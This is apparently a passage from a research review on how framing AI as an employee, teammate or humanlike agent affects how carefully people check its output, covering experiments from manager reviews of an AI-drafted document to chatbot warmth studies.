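Popular accounts have often left out that the result applies only to a minority of managers. When BCG announced the team's *Harvard Business Review* article, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), it said that managers identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, likewise described the result as if it held for everyone in the ALEX-3 group.

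Rogelberg also reported that people in that group worried more about AI replacing them. In the March draft, the label had no detectable effect on worries about job security. In their survey, however, Wiles and colleagues found that managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate were more worried about their jobs and had less trust in how the company would use AI, but were also more optimistic about AI. This correlation can't show that the word "teammate" caused any of these feelings, since companies that describe AI as a teammate may also be the ones changing people's jobs the fastest.

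### How firm is the result?

Among firms that put AI agents on their organization charts, managers were randomly assigned to read about either a tool or ALEX-3, so comparing the two groups is fair. But managers weren't randomly assigned to work at these firms. The experiment therefore can't show that putting an AI agent on the chart makes managers sensitive to the label, because something else about these firms or their managers might be the cause.

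The firms differ in several ways, including size, with 31% of their managers working at companies of more than 10,000 people, compared with 17% elsewhere. Wiles and colleagues checked whether company size, working in the technology industry or using AI every day could explain the pattern, and none of them could. The label shifted more responsibility to the AI system at smaller firms than at larger ones, the opposite of what we would expect if size were the explanation.

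They report no such check for seniority, which could matter. In firms that put AI agents on the organization chart, 43% of respondents held the lowest of three ranks, compared with 30% in other firms. Junior managers may be more used to sending documents to someone else for approval, and doing so may seem more natural when the draft comes from an "employee" than when it comes from a tool.

The result also comes from small groups. The draft does not give their sizes, but if 23% of each group worked at firms that put AI agents on their org charts, roughly 60 of those managers read about the tool and 60 about ALEX-3. The researchers could not calculate an F1 score for 100 of the 813 managers, which leaves perhaps 55 per label. A manager who flagged nothing had no score, so anyone who accepted all of ALEX-3's work would drop out of the analysis. These missing scores probably didn't create the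 result, because the share of managers without a submitted review was similar under both labels.

With so few people, the estimates are imprecise. The graphs in the draft show 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals and make the effects look more certain. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% interval for the change in F1 runs from roughly no drop to a drop of about 0.14, and the interval for requests for further review runs from an increase of about 7 points to about 37. An experiment would need about 135 managers per label, all from firms that chart AI agents, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in F1 of 0.07. This one had fewer than half that number, so the drop it found may well be an overestimate.

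It also matters whether the researchers chose this subgroup before they saw the data, because dividing people up in enough ways will eventually produce a difference by chance. The March draft divides people mainly by whether their firm lists AI agents on its organisational chart. There is a good theoretical reason for this, since "AI employee" may sound like empty talk to people who have never worked with one. However, Wiles and colleagues had not registered it in advance as their main split. According to Bedard, the researchers balanced the three groups by field, how often managers review other people's work and how much they use AI, but not by this split.

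Some of the findings are more vulnerable to this problem than others. The increase in requests for review is the best supported, and the shift in responsibility is the weakest. If the label had the same effect in both kinds of firm, a gap as large as the one in requests for review would arise by chance in about one in 250 experiments. The gap in F1 would arise in about one in 30, and the two gaps in responsibility in between one in 12 and one in 17.

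The drop in F1 may also look bigger than it is because Wiles and colleagues assumed, to gain precision, that the difference between the tool and the human Alex was the same in both kinds of firm. In their separate estimate, managers at firms that chart AI agents scored about 0.05 higher with Alex's drafts than with the tool's, while managers at other firms scored slightly lower. The assumption therefore raises the baseline against which the model compares ALEX-3. A direct comparison with the tool would probably show a somewhat smaller drop.

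The results for the human Alex are still informative. If managers checked any subordinate's work less than a tool's, they should also have caught fewer errors in Alex's drafts, and there was no sign of that. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee neither as a tool nor as a human employee. Their further test, which compares ALEX-3 directly with Alex, adds no independent evidence because it is the same regression with a different baseline, and its key coefficients are identical to the earlier ones.

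### What the descriptions changed besides the label

The tool and ALEX-3 differed in apparent experience as well as in name. Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while those in the ALEX-3 group read that it had joined their team six months earlier. A sensible manager would check a new system more closely than one that had drafted documents for six months without any reported trouble. Some of the missed errors may therefore reflect ALEX-3's apparent experience.

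The six months of service can't easily explain the whole pattern, because managers at other firms read about the same six months and did not check ALEX-3's work any less. Alex had also been on the team for six months, although the researchers described him as a recent hire. The length of service might still have mattered more to managers with real AI agents on their organization charts, who could more easily imagine six months of work from one.

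The descriptions also differed in who had written the drafts. A manager who "used" a tool had in effect written the documents, while ALEX-3 had written its own. People may check a document more carefully when they regard it as theirs, whatever the software is called. An experimenter could separate these influences by telling some managers that they had used ALEX-3 to write the drafts, and others that a tool had produced them overnight without their involvement. This experiment tests the combined effect of a title, a name, a place on the chart, a length of service and authorship. Companies that introduce AI employees often adopt several of these together, so the combination is realistic, but the result does not show what effect the word "employee" would have alone.

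### Were the managers right to ask for another review?

Missing more errors while asking for more help may not reflect a simple decline in diligence, because the experiment rewarded managers for asking when they had done badly. Wiles and colleagues first asked managers whether they wanted somebody to review the documents again, and nearly everyone said yes, including about 97% of the tool group. They then added stakes. Managers who asked for another review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who declined kept the tickets they had.

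Managers at firms that chart AI agents caught only 37% of the errors on average, even in the tool group, so asking for help was probably the better choice for most of them. The researchers also calculated how often managers' choices matched their performance, counting a match when a manager asked for help after a poor review or declined it after a good one. The regression estimates imply that about 51% of choices in these firms matched in the tool group and about 68% in the ALEX-3 group. By this measure, the AI employee label led to better decisions about when to seek help.

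The managers may not have known that they were deciding better. The label made no detectable difference on a second version of the measure, which compares their choices with how well they thought they had done. They seem to have asked more often regardless of how they rated their own work. This happened to be the right choice because most of them had missed more than half of the errors. In a workplace where reviewers usually catch nearly everything, the same habit would mostly waste a colleague's time.

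The extra reviews could make up for the missed errors, depending on how many the second reviewer catches. Suppose the second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors, and managers who ask for a second review catch as many errors themselves as those who don't. With the tool, the first manager catches 37 of 100 errors, and a second review in half of the cases adds about 12, for a total of 49. With ALEX-3, the first manager catches 30, and a second review in 72% of the cases adds about 19, also for a total of 49. The documents would be equally accurate, but the company would pay for 22 more reviews per 100 managers. If the second reviewer is also told that an AI employee wrote the drafts, and therefore catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total with ALEX-3 falls to about 45.

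These figures are only an illustration, because no second review took place to show the documents' final quality. They do show that one person can check less without the organisation checking less, and how the loss could spread if each reviewer assumes that somebody else will be more careful.

### Overreliance without overtrust

Managers at firms that list AI agents on their organization charts overrelied on ALEX-3 more than on the tool, in that they left more of its errors uncorrected. It is much less clear that they overtrusted it, meaning that they believed it was more capable than it was. A manager who thinks an assistant's work is excellent has little reason to ask for another opinion, especially if asking may have a downside.

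Other results also count against overtrust. Managers who read about ALEX-3 were no more confident in signing off the documents than those who read about the tool, and no more likely to recommend giving such a system the authority to make decisions. Emma Wiles, who led the research, doesn't think the managers were especially impressed by ALEX-3. She told HCAMag that their attitude was more that "it's already not my job". Matthew Kropp, a co-author from BCG, described it to Rogelberg as "passing the buck", and Wiles and colleagues call it a "hot potato" effect in the later version of their paper.

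The managers' mistakes also suggest that they read ALEX-3's work less attentively, rather than trusting it more. If the label had only made them readier to accept the work, they should have flagged fewer correct passages as well as fewer errors. For every 100 errors in the documents, the averages imply roughly 37 correct flags and 16 mistaken ones with the tool, compared with 30 correct and 18 mistaken ones with ALEX-3. In signal detection theory, this looks more like a fall in d′, the ability to tell right from wrong output, than a shift in c, the threshold for flagging, towards accepting everything. Less attentive reading would lower d′. This evidence is only suggestive, because the fall in precision is less well supported than the fall in recall.

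Checking less isn't necessarily irrational either. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models mathematically how workers decide how much to delegate to an AI and how carefully to check it. In some cases in the model, a worker who rationally weighs the effort of checking against its benefits still checks too little for the employer's purposes, because the worker puts in the effort while the employer judges the outcome. In such a model, a manager who expects ALEX-3 to take part of the blame for a mistake would have less to gain from finding it, whatever the manager thinks of ALEX-3.

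The shift in responsibility fits this explanation, but it was only partial. With ALEX-3, managers at firms that list AI agents on the organization chart still assigned about 42% of the responsibility to themselves and about 27% to the AI system. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) describes the opposite shift, in which people hold a human more responsible when that human works with an AI. Both could be true, since a person may bear most of the blame for an AI's mistake and still bear less when the AI has a name and a place on the chart. When the drafts came from a tool, managers at firms that list AI agents also took less responsibility than other managers (51% compared with 62%), so the label in the experiment can't account for all of the difference.

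### Other experiments that count accepted errors

Very few experiments both vary a team label and count how many wrong outputs people accept. Walliser's naval game and the live experiment by Flathmann and colleagues varied the label but did not count accepted errors.

The closest comparison is the second study by Chen and colleagues. A video presenting a language model as a companion made little difference to how often people agreed with the model, which was wrong half the time. That matches the average result for the managers, although a companion is not an employee and none of the participants had to approve anyone's work. Neither experiment supports the idea that describing an AI as friendlier or more human generally makes people accept more errors.

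Calling an AI a "collaborator" instead of an employee might encourage people to check its work. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, starts from the idea that people will converse with an AI they see as a "collaborator" but will ask one question of a "tool" and take the answer. It cites earlier research in which only professionals who actively questioned an AI's output benefited from using it. ALEX-3's managers received finished drafts from a subordinate and had to approve them without any such conversation. That arrangement gives people an opportunity to pass the checking on to someone else, which a shared task may not.

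## Why would a label change how people treat the same machine?

Psychologists have proposed at least four ways a word such as "teammate" could change how people treat an otherwise identical machine. People may attribute a mind to it, treat it as a member of their group, leave responsibility to it, or feel threatened by it. The first three should make people accept more of its mistakes, and the fourth should make them accept fewer. Experiments show that labels can lead people to see more of a mind in an AI, and that people treat robots on their own team better than robots on an opposing one. But none of these experiments tested whether a label makes people accept wrong answers through one of these processes.

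### Four causal chains

Mind perception means attributing mental states to something. Researchers usually divide it into agency (the capacity to plan and act on intentions) and conscious experience (the capacity to feel and sense). A screener who hears that the X-ray program is a teammate may infer that it thinks about each bag. She then expects good judgement from it and accepts more of its recommendations, right or wrong, so overreliance rises and underreliance falls. In signal detection terms, her threshold for accepting a recommendation (c) falls, while her ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones (d′) stays about the same.

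Group membership could have a similar effect even if the screener doesn't believe the program has a mind. People favour their own side even when the sides are arbitrary, so she may give the program the benefit of the doubt because it is on her team. If so, she should also favour it over an identical program on another team.

A screener can pass responsibility to a machine without having a good opinion of it. A teammate seems able to share the blame for a missed knife in a way that a tool can't, so she has less reason to search the image carefully. As she pays less attention, she misses more of the program's errors, which lowers her sensitivity (d′).

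Calling the program a teammate rather than a tool can also have the opposite effect, because the screener may worry that a teammate could one day take her job. If she reacts by rejecting more of the program's recommendations, overreliance falls but underreliance rises. If she looks harder for its mistakes, to show that the airport still needs her, overreliance falls and her decisions improve.

In each explanation, the label changes a person's state of mind, which then changes their decision. Experimenters can establish the first effect by assigning labels at random. The second is harder to establish because people differ in how much mind they see in the machine, or how much threat they perceive, for many reasons besides the label.

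### What people infer from the word "teammate"

In *What's in a Name?*, Alexandra Harris-Watson, Changyoon Byun and Lindsay Larson tested the explanation based on mind perception. They first surveyed 751 US employees who used AI at least weekly. Each employee rated how far they considered one AI system from work to be a tool, a support and a teammate. Employees who saw the system more as a teammate also attributed more agency and conscious experience to it.

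The two parts of mind perception were associated with different kinds of acceptance. Employees who saw more agency in the AI found it more useful and easier to use, and had more cognitive trust in it, meaning they judged it reliable and competent. Those who saw more conscious experience in it had more affective trust, the sense that it cares about the people it works with. These are correlations, so cause and effect are uncertain, as they are in the results of Hoffmann and colleagues.

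The researchers then ran two experiments in which students read about a newcomer joining their team. In the first, with 485 students, the newcomer was either a person or an AI and was introduced as either a "teammate" or a "support". On a seven-point scale, students rated the AI's agency at an average of 4.68 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called a support, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The label had no detectable effect on how much conscious experience they attributed to the AI. It also made no difference to how they saw the human newcomer, because people already assume that a human colleague has a mind.

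"Support" may be too close to "teammate" for a strong test. In the second experiment, 505 students read only about an AI, which the text called either a "tool" or a "teammate". This time, students attributed more agency and more conscious experience to the AI when it was called a "teammate". Because the labels were assigned at random, this is causal evidence for the first link. The evidence is weakened by the exclusion of nearly half of the 950 students who took part, for inattention or for failing questions about the text. If one label was easier to remember than the other, the students who remained in the two groups may have differed from the start.

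### When opposite effects hide each other

If "teammate" makes people see more agency in an AI, and people who see more agency find an AI more useful, the label ought to make the AI seem more useful. In the last experiment it didn't. To see why, Harris-Watson and colleagues used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a label into a part that passes through some intermediate belief and a part that doesn't:

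total effect = a × b + c′

Here a is the effect of the label on perceived agency, and b is the difference in perceived usefulness associated with one more point of perceived agency among people who saw the same label. Their product is the indirect effect. The direct effect, c′ (unrelated to the c of signal detection theory), is the rest of the label's effect on perceived usefulness. When the indirect and direct effects have opposite signs, statisticians call this inconsistent mediation. The two effects can then offset each other, and a researcher who looks only at the total may conclude that the label had no effect.

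| Outcome | Effect of "teammate" through agency | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| Intention to interact with the AI | +0.13 | −0.35 | −0.22 |

The sums are only approximate because they leave out any effect that passes through conscious experience. For two of the three outcomes, the label had no significant correlation with the students' ratings until the analysis took mind perception into account, which fits the idea that the label has good and bad effects that partly offset each other. The sums are all negative, so these effects did not balance. If anything, the students were slightly less willing to accept the AI when the text called it a teammate.

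The direct effect is easy to overinterpret because it is only what remains after subtracting the indirect effect from the total effect. The labels were assigned at random, but the students' beliefs about agency were not. A student who is enthusiastic about AI will probably rate it highly on both agency and usefulness, which inflates b. This makes the indirect effect look too positive and the direct effect too negative. The wording of the questionnaire could also matter. In the earlier student experiment, the questions repeated the label, asking whether the "teammate" or the "support" would be flexible to interact with. If the later one did the same, students may have answered partly about teammates and tools in general. People expect a tool to be easy to handle but know that a teammate can be difficult, which may help explain why the largest negative effect is on ease of interaction.

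Harris-Watson and colleagues report that the negative direct effect was not consistent across their studies. They also measured intentions rather than behaviour. No student worked with the AI, so none had a chance to accept one of its errors. The researchers suggest that framing effects may be largest when people rate an AI from a short description.

For trust, only the indirect effects were clear. The label raised cognitive trust by 0.15 through agency and affective trust by 0.13 through conscious experience. These estimates also depend on b, so the same uncertainty about cause applies to them.

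### More mind, but no more reliance

The video experiments by Chen and colleagues support the first link with a different method and a different word, "companion". In the first experiment, before rating their trust, participants rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Those who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. They rated both cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62) higher, though the emotional ratings were still near the bottom of the scale. The difference persisted when the researchers dropped the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers were not merely repeating what they had heard. It appeared again in the second experiment.

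However, seeing more of a mind in the models did not lead people to trust them more. Trust was lowest after the companion video and highest after the tool video. The tool video did not make the models seem to have more of a mind, so any effect it had on trust must have come from something else.

The videos also did not change how often people agreed with the fictitious model Theta overall. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often. The odds of agreement were about 18% higher for each additional point on the scale. There was no such relation for attributing emotional capacities.

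If the correlation is entirely causal, the companion video's increase of about half a point in cognitive ratings would raise agreement from about 75.5% to 77%. An experiment with 150 people per group can't reliably detect a change that small, so the null result doesn't rule the chain out. But the estimate suggests that people who attribute somewhat more of a mind to a machine would accept only one or two more of its answers in every hundred, at least on factual questions. The effect might be larger if beliefs changed more or the task called for more judgement.

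### Robots on one's own team

Experiments on group membership show stronger effects on behaviour, though most concern kindness rather than reliance. Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, brought 81 students into the laboratory, usually four at a time, and split each group into two opposing teams, each with two people and two robots. The teams competed to guess the prices of products, and each team's answer was the average of its members' guesses. After each round, one member of the winning team supposedly chose how loud a blast of noise each of the eight players would hear. Every player had to get a different volume, so sparing one player meant a louder blast for another. The experimenter told the students that the noise was as unpleasant for the robots as for people.

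Students gave softer noise blasts to their own team's robots than to the people on the other team. This was true both for students who had played with Naos, small humanoid robots that introduced themselves by name, and for those who had played with round machines on wheels that only beeped. Students still favoured humans over robots within each team, but a player's team mattered more than whether the player was human.

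Beliefs about robots' minds don't easily explain why students treated robots on their own team differently. Students rated the robots' capacity to feel at an average of 3.7 out of 7 on their own team and 3.9 on the opposing team, and they saw no more agency in their own team's members. *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* reports similar evidence from four experiments with 361 people. Participants felt more empathy for members of their own team and more pleasure at opponents' misfortunes, and whether the robots looked human did not consistently matter. Those who identified more with their team showed a stronger bias.

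But a student who spares a robot a loud noise may still ignore its advice. *The black sheep effect* (Steain, Stanton and Stevens, 2019) measured both preference and advice-taking. Psychology students in Sydney followed a hidden object on a screen as three cups changed places. Two identical Nao robots also gave answers, and the students could switch to a robot's answer. The researchers told the students that cognitive psychologists at their own university had designed the program for one robot, "Psyc Bot", and that engineers in Cape Town had designed the program for the other, "Eng Bot". A hidden experimenter actually controlled both robots.

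In a first experiment with 18 students, 15 chose Psyc Bot for a further task, and on average the students sat 14 centimetres closer to it. Yet they switched to its answers no more often than to Eng Bot's. Agreement between the robots affected their answers far more. When both robots gave the same alternative answer, the students adopted it 54% of the time, and when the robots gave two different alternatives, they never switched. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of group membership.

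A second experiment, with 72 students, bears more directly on overreliance. One robot gave the right answer on 90% of trials and the other on 70%. Students took less advice from the less accurate robot when it was Eng Bot, but when it was Psyc Bot, its accuracy made no significant difference to how often they followed it. As the group chain predicts, shared membership seems to have kept students following a poor adviser. But on questionnaires, students rated an inaccurate Psyc Bot as less trustworthy than an inaccurate Eng Bot, and they also sat further away from it. Psychologists call this the black sheep effect, in which people judge a disappointing member of their own group more harshly than a disappointing outsider.

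The students never learned which answers were right, so the only sign they had that a robot was inaccurate was that it disagreed with them more often. Steain and colleagues also counted how often students switched to a robot's answer, without separating good switches from bad ones. The cover story gave Psyc Bot an advantage besides group membership, because a program based on research into human vision might reasonably seem better at following moving cups. The study included no engineering students, who might have favoured the other robot.

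The word "teammate" alone also probably can't make a machine part of the group. Both robots in Sydney were supposed to be on the student's team. Fraune's students shared a score with their robots, wore the same coloured armbands as them and faced opponents. When Nass and colleagues gave students and a computer a common team name and little else, they detected no effect.

### Fear of the new colleague

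Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that feeling threatened could explain the negative direct effect in their last experiment, but they did not measure threat there. The idea has some informal support. Harris-Watson told Hoffa in the Purdue University article *Teammate or tool?* that ordinary people usually react badly to the idea of AI teammates because it makes them think about job security and whether their employer still values them. *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) also names fear of replacement, along with the tendency to favour one's own group, as an influence on how workers react to robots.

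There is causal evidence that some descriptions of AI make it seem more threatening. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient did more to make people attribute a mind to it, but describing it as autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening.

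This complicates the division into four chains. Autonomy is close to agency, the part of mind perception that was associated with usefulness among the employees. Inferring that a machine can choose its own actions could therefore make it look both more capable and more dangerous. Which reaction is stronger may depend on the setting. Harris-Watson and colleagues mention earlier research in a retirement home, where residents who saw less agency in a robot were more likely to use it.

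But Pauketat and colleagues measured how threatening people found AI in general, and a person who worries about AI's effect on society may still accept its advice about a budget. They also did not test the word "teammate". In the experiment with managers by Wiles and colleagues, calling the AI an "employee" had no detectable effect on worries about job security. The first link in the threat chain is therefore plausible, but there is very little evidence that a workplace label triggers the chain.

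### Telling the mechanisms apart

The main evidence on responsibility comes from Wiles and colleagues, who found weak evidence of a shift in responsibility among managers whose firms list AI agents on their organization charts. Nobody randomly assigned responsibility to test whether it changed how carefully the managers read, so the link between responsibility and careful reading is inferred from a correlation.

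| Mechanism | Predicted overreliance | What would set it apart | Evidence that a label or role triggers it | Evidence that it changes reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributing a mind | More | Readier acceptance of right and wrong advice alike | Causal, from student vignettes and videos | A small correlation |
| Group membership | More | Preference over an identical machine on another team | Causal for shared teams, doubtful for a name alone | Mixed results on advice-taking |
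| Passing on responsibility | More | Less careful checking without a higher opinion of the machine | A shift among some managers | Inferred |
| Feeling threatened | Less | More rejection, or closer checking | Causal for descriptions of autonomy, not shown for "teammate" | Inferred |

An experiment could separate these mechanisms by randomly assigning participants to hear the same AI called a "tool" or a "teammate", and blocking one mechanism at a time. To test responsibility, the experimenters would tell a random half of each group that the participants alone would answer for any mistake. If the word "teammate" led participants to accept more of the AI's errors only in the other half, responsibility would be the likely cause. To test threat, the experimenters could assure half of the participants that the system would never replace staff. Explaining plainly how the program computes its answers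 could block the belief that it has a mind, and placing the same "teammate" on a rival team would show whether group membership matters.

The experimenters would also have to measure all four reactions after each change, because beliefs about machines tend to change together. Pauketat and colleagues found, for example, that people who read about a sentient AI also thought it more autonomous. The experimenters would need about 3,100 people, or about 785 in each of four groups, to detect that blocking one mechanism eliminates a label effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

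## Do a human name, voice or face make people follow a machine more?

A human name, voice or face sometimes makes people follow a machine more, but the effect is smaller and less reliable than the best-known experiments suggest. In a laboratory study, people depended more on a medical aid when a picture of a doctor appeared beside its advice. In a later trial with 494 people, a similar picture made almost no difference. People who chatted with a warm, named chatbot entrusted no more to it than people who used a plain one. On average, people give higher trust ratings to machines with humanlike features. It is much less clear whether these features lead people to accept more wrong advice, because few experimenters have separately counted how often people accept it.

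Humanlike features are separate from team labels. Unlike a voice, a label such as "teammate" is a claim about the machine's role. People may hear the label only once, when someone introduces the machine, but they hear the voice every time they use the machine.

### A car called Iris

Researchers usually cite *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) among the evidence for an effect. Waytz and his colleagues randomly assigned 100 people in a driving simulator to three groups. One group drove an ordinary car, and another had a car that could control its own steering and speed. The third had the same self-driving car, but the researchers called it Iris, referred to it as female and gave it a recorded human voice.

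After a drive of about six minutes, participants rated how much they trusted the car. On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash that was practically unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault. Waytz and colleagues reasoned that people who trusted their car would stay calmer, so they measured the change in each person's heart rate. They also asked 42 students to watch videos of the participants and judge how startled each one looked.

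People in Iris were 0.68 standard deviations calmer in the crash than people in the plain self-driving car, and they blamed the car and its makers less. Their trust ratings were also higher, but not significantly. The published statistics imply a difference in trust of about 0.3 standard deviations, which would usually not be statistically significant with about 33 people per group.

Staying calm in a crash is different from relying on the car, though. Iris suggested when to use the self-driving features, which people switched on themselves, but the researchers did not report how often people followed the suggestions. The closest measure of whether people checked on the machine was how much time they spent looking away from the simulator, which hardly differed (2.7% of the drive with Iris and 2.8% with the plain car). So few people looked away at all that this measure could not have revealed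 much of a difference.

In the plain-car group, the experimenter read out a script about the car's features and what was about to happen, and Iris's recordings followed the same script. Both groups therefore heard much the same information, but it seemed to come from the car only in the Iris group. This comparison fairly tests a name and voice together but can't separate their effects.

Waytz and colleagues argue that Iris gained trust because she seemed to have more of a mind, and their statistical analysis fits this. However, their four questions about the car's mind asked how smart it was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. A person could rate a car highly on all four just because it drives well. The questions therefore overlap with trust in the car's driving, so it is less surprising that people who gave the car higher ratings for mind also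 trusted it more.

### A doctor's picture beside the advice

Pak, Fink and colleagues (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, came closer to measuring whether people follow a machine. They asked 45 students and 45 adults aged 64 to 83, none of whom had diabetes, to answer 30 questions about managing the disease. A third of each age group had no help, a third had a smartphone aid with a picture of gears, and the rest had the same aid with a photograph of a smiling young female doctor.

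The aid suggested an answer to each of 30 questions and was wrong on 10. People could agree or disagree with it. They could look at the alternatives before deciding, but they lost 30 seconds if they did. They learned the right answer after every question, so they had many chances to find out how good the aid was.

The researchers gave these choices a dependence score from 1 (rejecting the suggestion at once) to 4 (accepting it at once), so a higher score can mean more agreement, less checking or both.

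| | Students: gears | Students: doctor | Older adults: gears | Older adults: doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.40 | 5.20 | 5.12 |
| Dependence (1–4) | 2.98 | 3.29 | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Correct answers | 62% | 65% | 63% | 66% |

The picture of the doctor raised the students' trust by nearly a point but did not change the older adults' trust. Yet both groups depended on the aid more when they saw the picture. Asking only about trust would have missed its effect on the older adults.

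Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions of the aid. Pak and colleagues suggest that people who trusted the aid more depended on it more, and so performed better and faster, but their figures show this benefit only when comparing people who had an aid with people who had none. People without an aid answered about half of the questions correctly.

Each combination of age and aid had only 15 participants, so any significant difference between two of these groups is probably overestimated. The photograph also showed a doctor, so participants may have responded to a sign of medical expertise and not just to a human face.

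### The same idea with 494 people

Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of Laypersons’ Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, based their design partly on this experiment but recruited a much larger group, 494 US residents without professional medical training. Each participant read about a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes and decided whether he needed health care or could look after himself. A mock symptom-checker app then always recommended the opposite, and the participant made a final decision.

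The app's screen showed a picture of a physician, an icon representing AI or an invented company logo. Nearly everyone (97%) later recalled which picture they had seen.

Whether the app was presented with a physician, an AI icon or a logo made no detectable difference to how much people trusted it or how often they followed it. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.50 with the physician and the AI icon, and 4.51 with the logo. People changed their answer to match the app's in 79.4% of cases with the physician, 76.4% with the AI icon and 77.5% with the logo.

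The trial is stronger evidence about trust than about behaviour. Judging from the published averages, the physician probably changed trust by no more than about 0.2 points in either direction, so an increase like the one among Pak's students is unlikely. The effect on following advice could be anything from a fall of 7 percentage points to a rise of 11, and a rise of 11 points would matter a great deal to a company with a million users.

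Kopka and colleagues think that a humanlike picture may affect trust only when people can judge how accurate an aid is. Their participants received one recommendation and never learned whether it was right, while Pak's received 30 and got feedback on each. If so, the null result applies to an app that someone opens once to check a rash, and less to a screener who works with the same program all year. The picture also had less room to increase reliance, since more than three-quarters of people followed the app when it showed only a logo. Even among the 34 people who said they were completely certain of their first answer, 19 switched.

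A simpler explanation is that the earlier effect was partly luck. Nothing in the two experiments can rule that out.

### Chatbots with names, voices and warmth

A language model already writes fluent sentences, answers questions and apologises, so a chatbot seems fairly human even without a name or a friendly tone. Experimenters who add these are testing whether making it seem slightly more human makes a difference.

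*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such test. In it, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with the same model, GPT-4o, about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers varied the model's presentation and its social manner independently. The presentation features were a human emoji, a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length. The social features included warmth, empathy and follow-up questions. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

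People who met the version with both sets of features rated it about 0.4 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than people who met the version with neither. They also wrote more to it, but they did not trust it more. In a game with real incentives, where players decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI, the two versions differed by 0.002 standard deviations. The sample was large enough to show that any true difference was very probably smaller than 0.2 standard deviations.

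This kind of game measures whether people expect the chatbot to be fair with their points. Someone might think a chatbot is generous but still doubt its tax advice. So the result is evidence against a general rise in trust, but the game doesn't directly test whether people follow recommendations.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues stress that responses varied by country. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the version with the name and informal style but not the added warmth. These comparisons are exploratory. There are 108 of them (six countries, three humanlike versions and six outcomes), so about five would be significant by chance even if the features had no effect in any country.

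The features also didn't change people's ratings of the chatbot's competence and intelligence, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suspect that this is why trust stayed the same. An experiment in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The researchers instructed a Gemini model to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and of competence. The 58 people in this part of the study tried every combination and rated the chatbot after each one.

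Raising the chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. The same change in warmth increased trust by 0.6 points. Almost all of that increase came between minimal and medium warmth, so people may have been penalizing coldness more than rewarding friendliness. Warmth also raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 1.3 points, while competence had no significant effect on those ratings.

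People in this experiment had good reason to trust the more competent chatbot, because its instructions made its answers more capable and coherent. The smaller effect of warmth on trust is harder to justify, because a friendly tone doesn't make an answer more accurate. Kadambi and colleagues did not test whether people acted on what the chatbot told them.

A voice may influence people more than a friendly style does. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 American adults received answers from a simulated language model, either as text alone or as text with speech. Those who also heard a voice found the system more humanlike and rated its information as more accurate. Since reading an answer aloud doesn't change its accuracy, the voice made people's judgments less correct, unless they had underrated the text to begin with.

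The same experiment varied whether the model called itself "I" or "the system". Using "I" made the information seem more accurate and less risky, but in only one of the contexts tested. Designers worried about misplaced trust would therefore gain more from examining the voice than from banning "I".

Age may matter here too, though not in the same way as it did with the doctor's picture. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, varied the same two features for 1,530 people from four generations, and the youngest group, aged 18 to 26, gave consistently lower ratings. In the diabetes experiment, people of about that age were the ones whose trust rose. People that age today have grown up with machines that talk, which might make a voice less impressive to them, but their lower ratings don't necessarily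 mean that the features affect them differently.

### Thinking that a chatbot is clever or that it has feelings

Humanlike features might work by making people believe that a machine has a mind, and a label could work the same way. But believing that a machine is intelligent seems to have different effects from believing that it has feelings. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) found that people who credited a language model with more intelligence took more of its advice, while people who thought it more conscious did not. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their second video experiment.

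Both findings are correlations, so they can't prove that believing in a chatbot's intelligence makes people follow it. But they fit the experiments on warmth, since a chatbot that asks about your day may seem more alive without seeming better at tasks such as arithmetic.

It's also unclear how seriously people hold these beliefs. In a first study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries rate a chatbot on a list of qualities, and 75% placed it on the conscious side of the scale. When the same people described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation, and more than a fifth mentioned how quickly it replied. The rating question may have prompted a belief that few people would otherwise have thought about.

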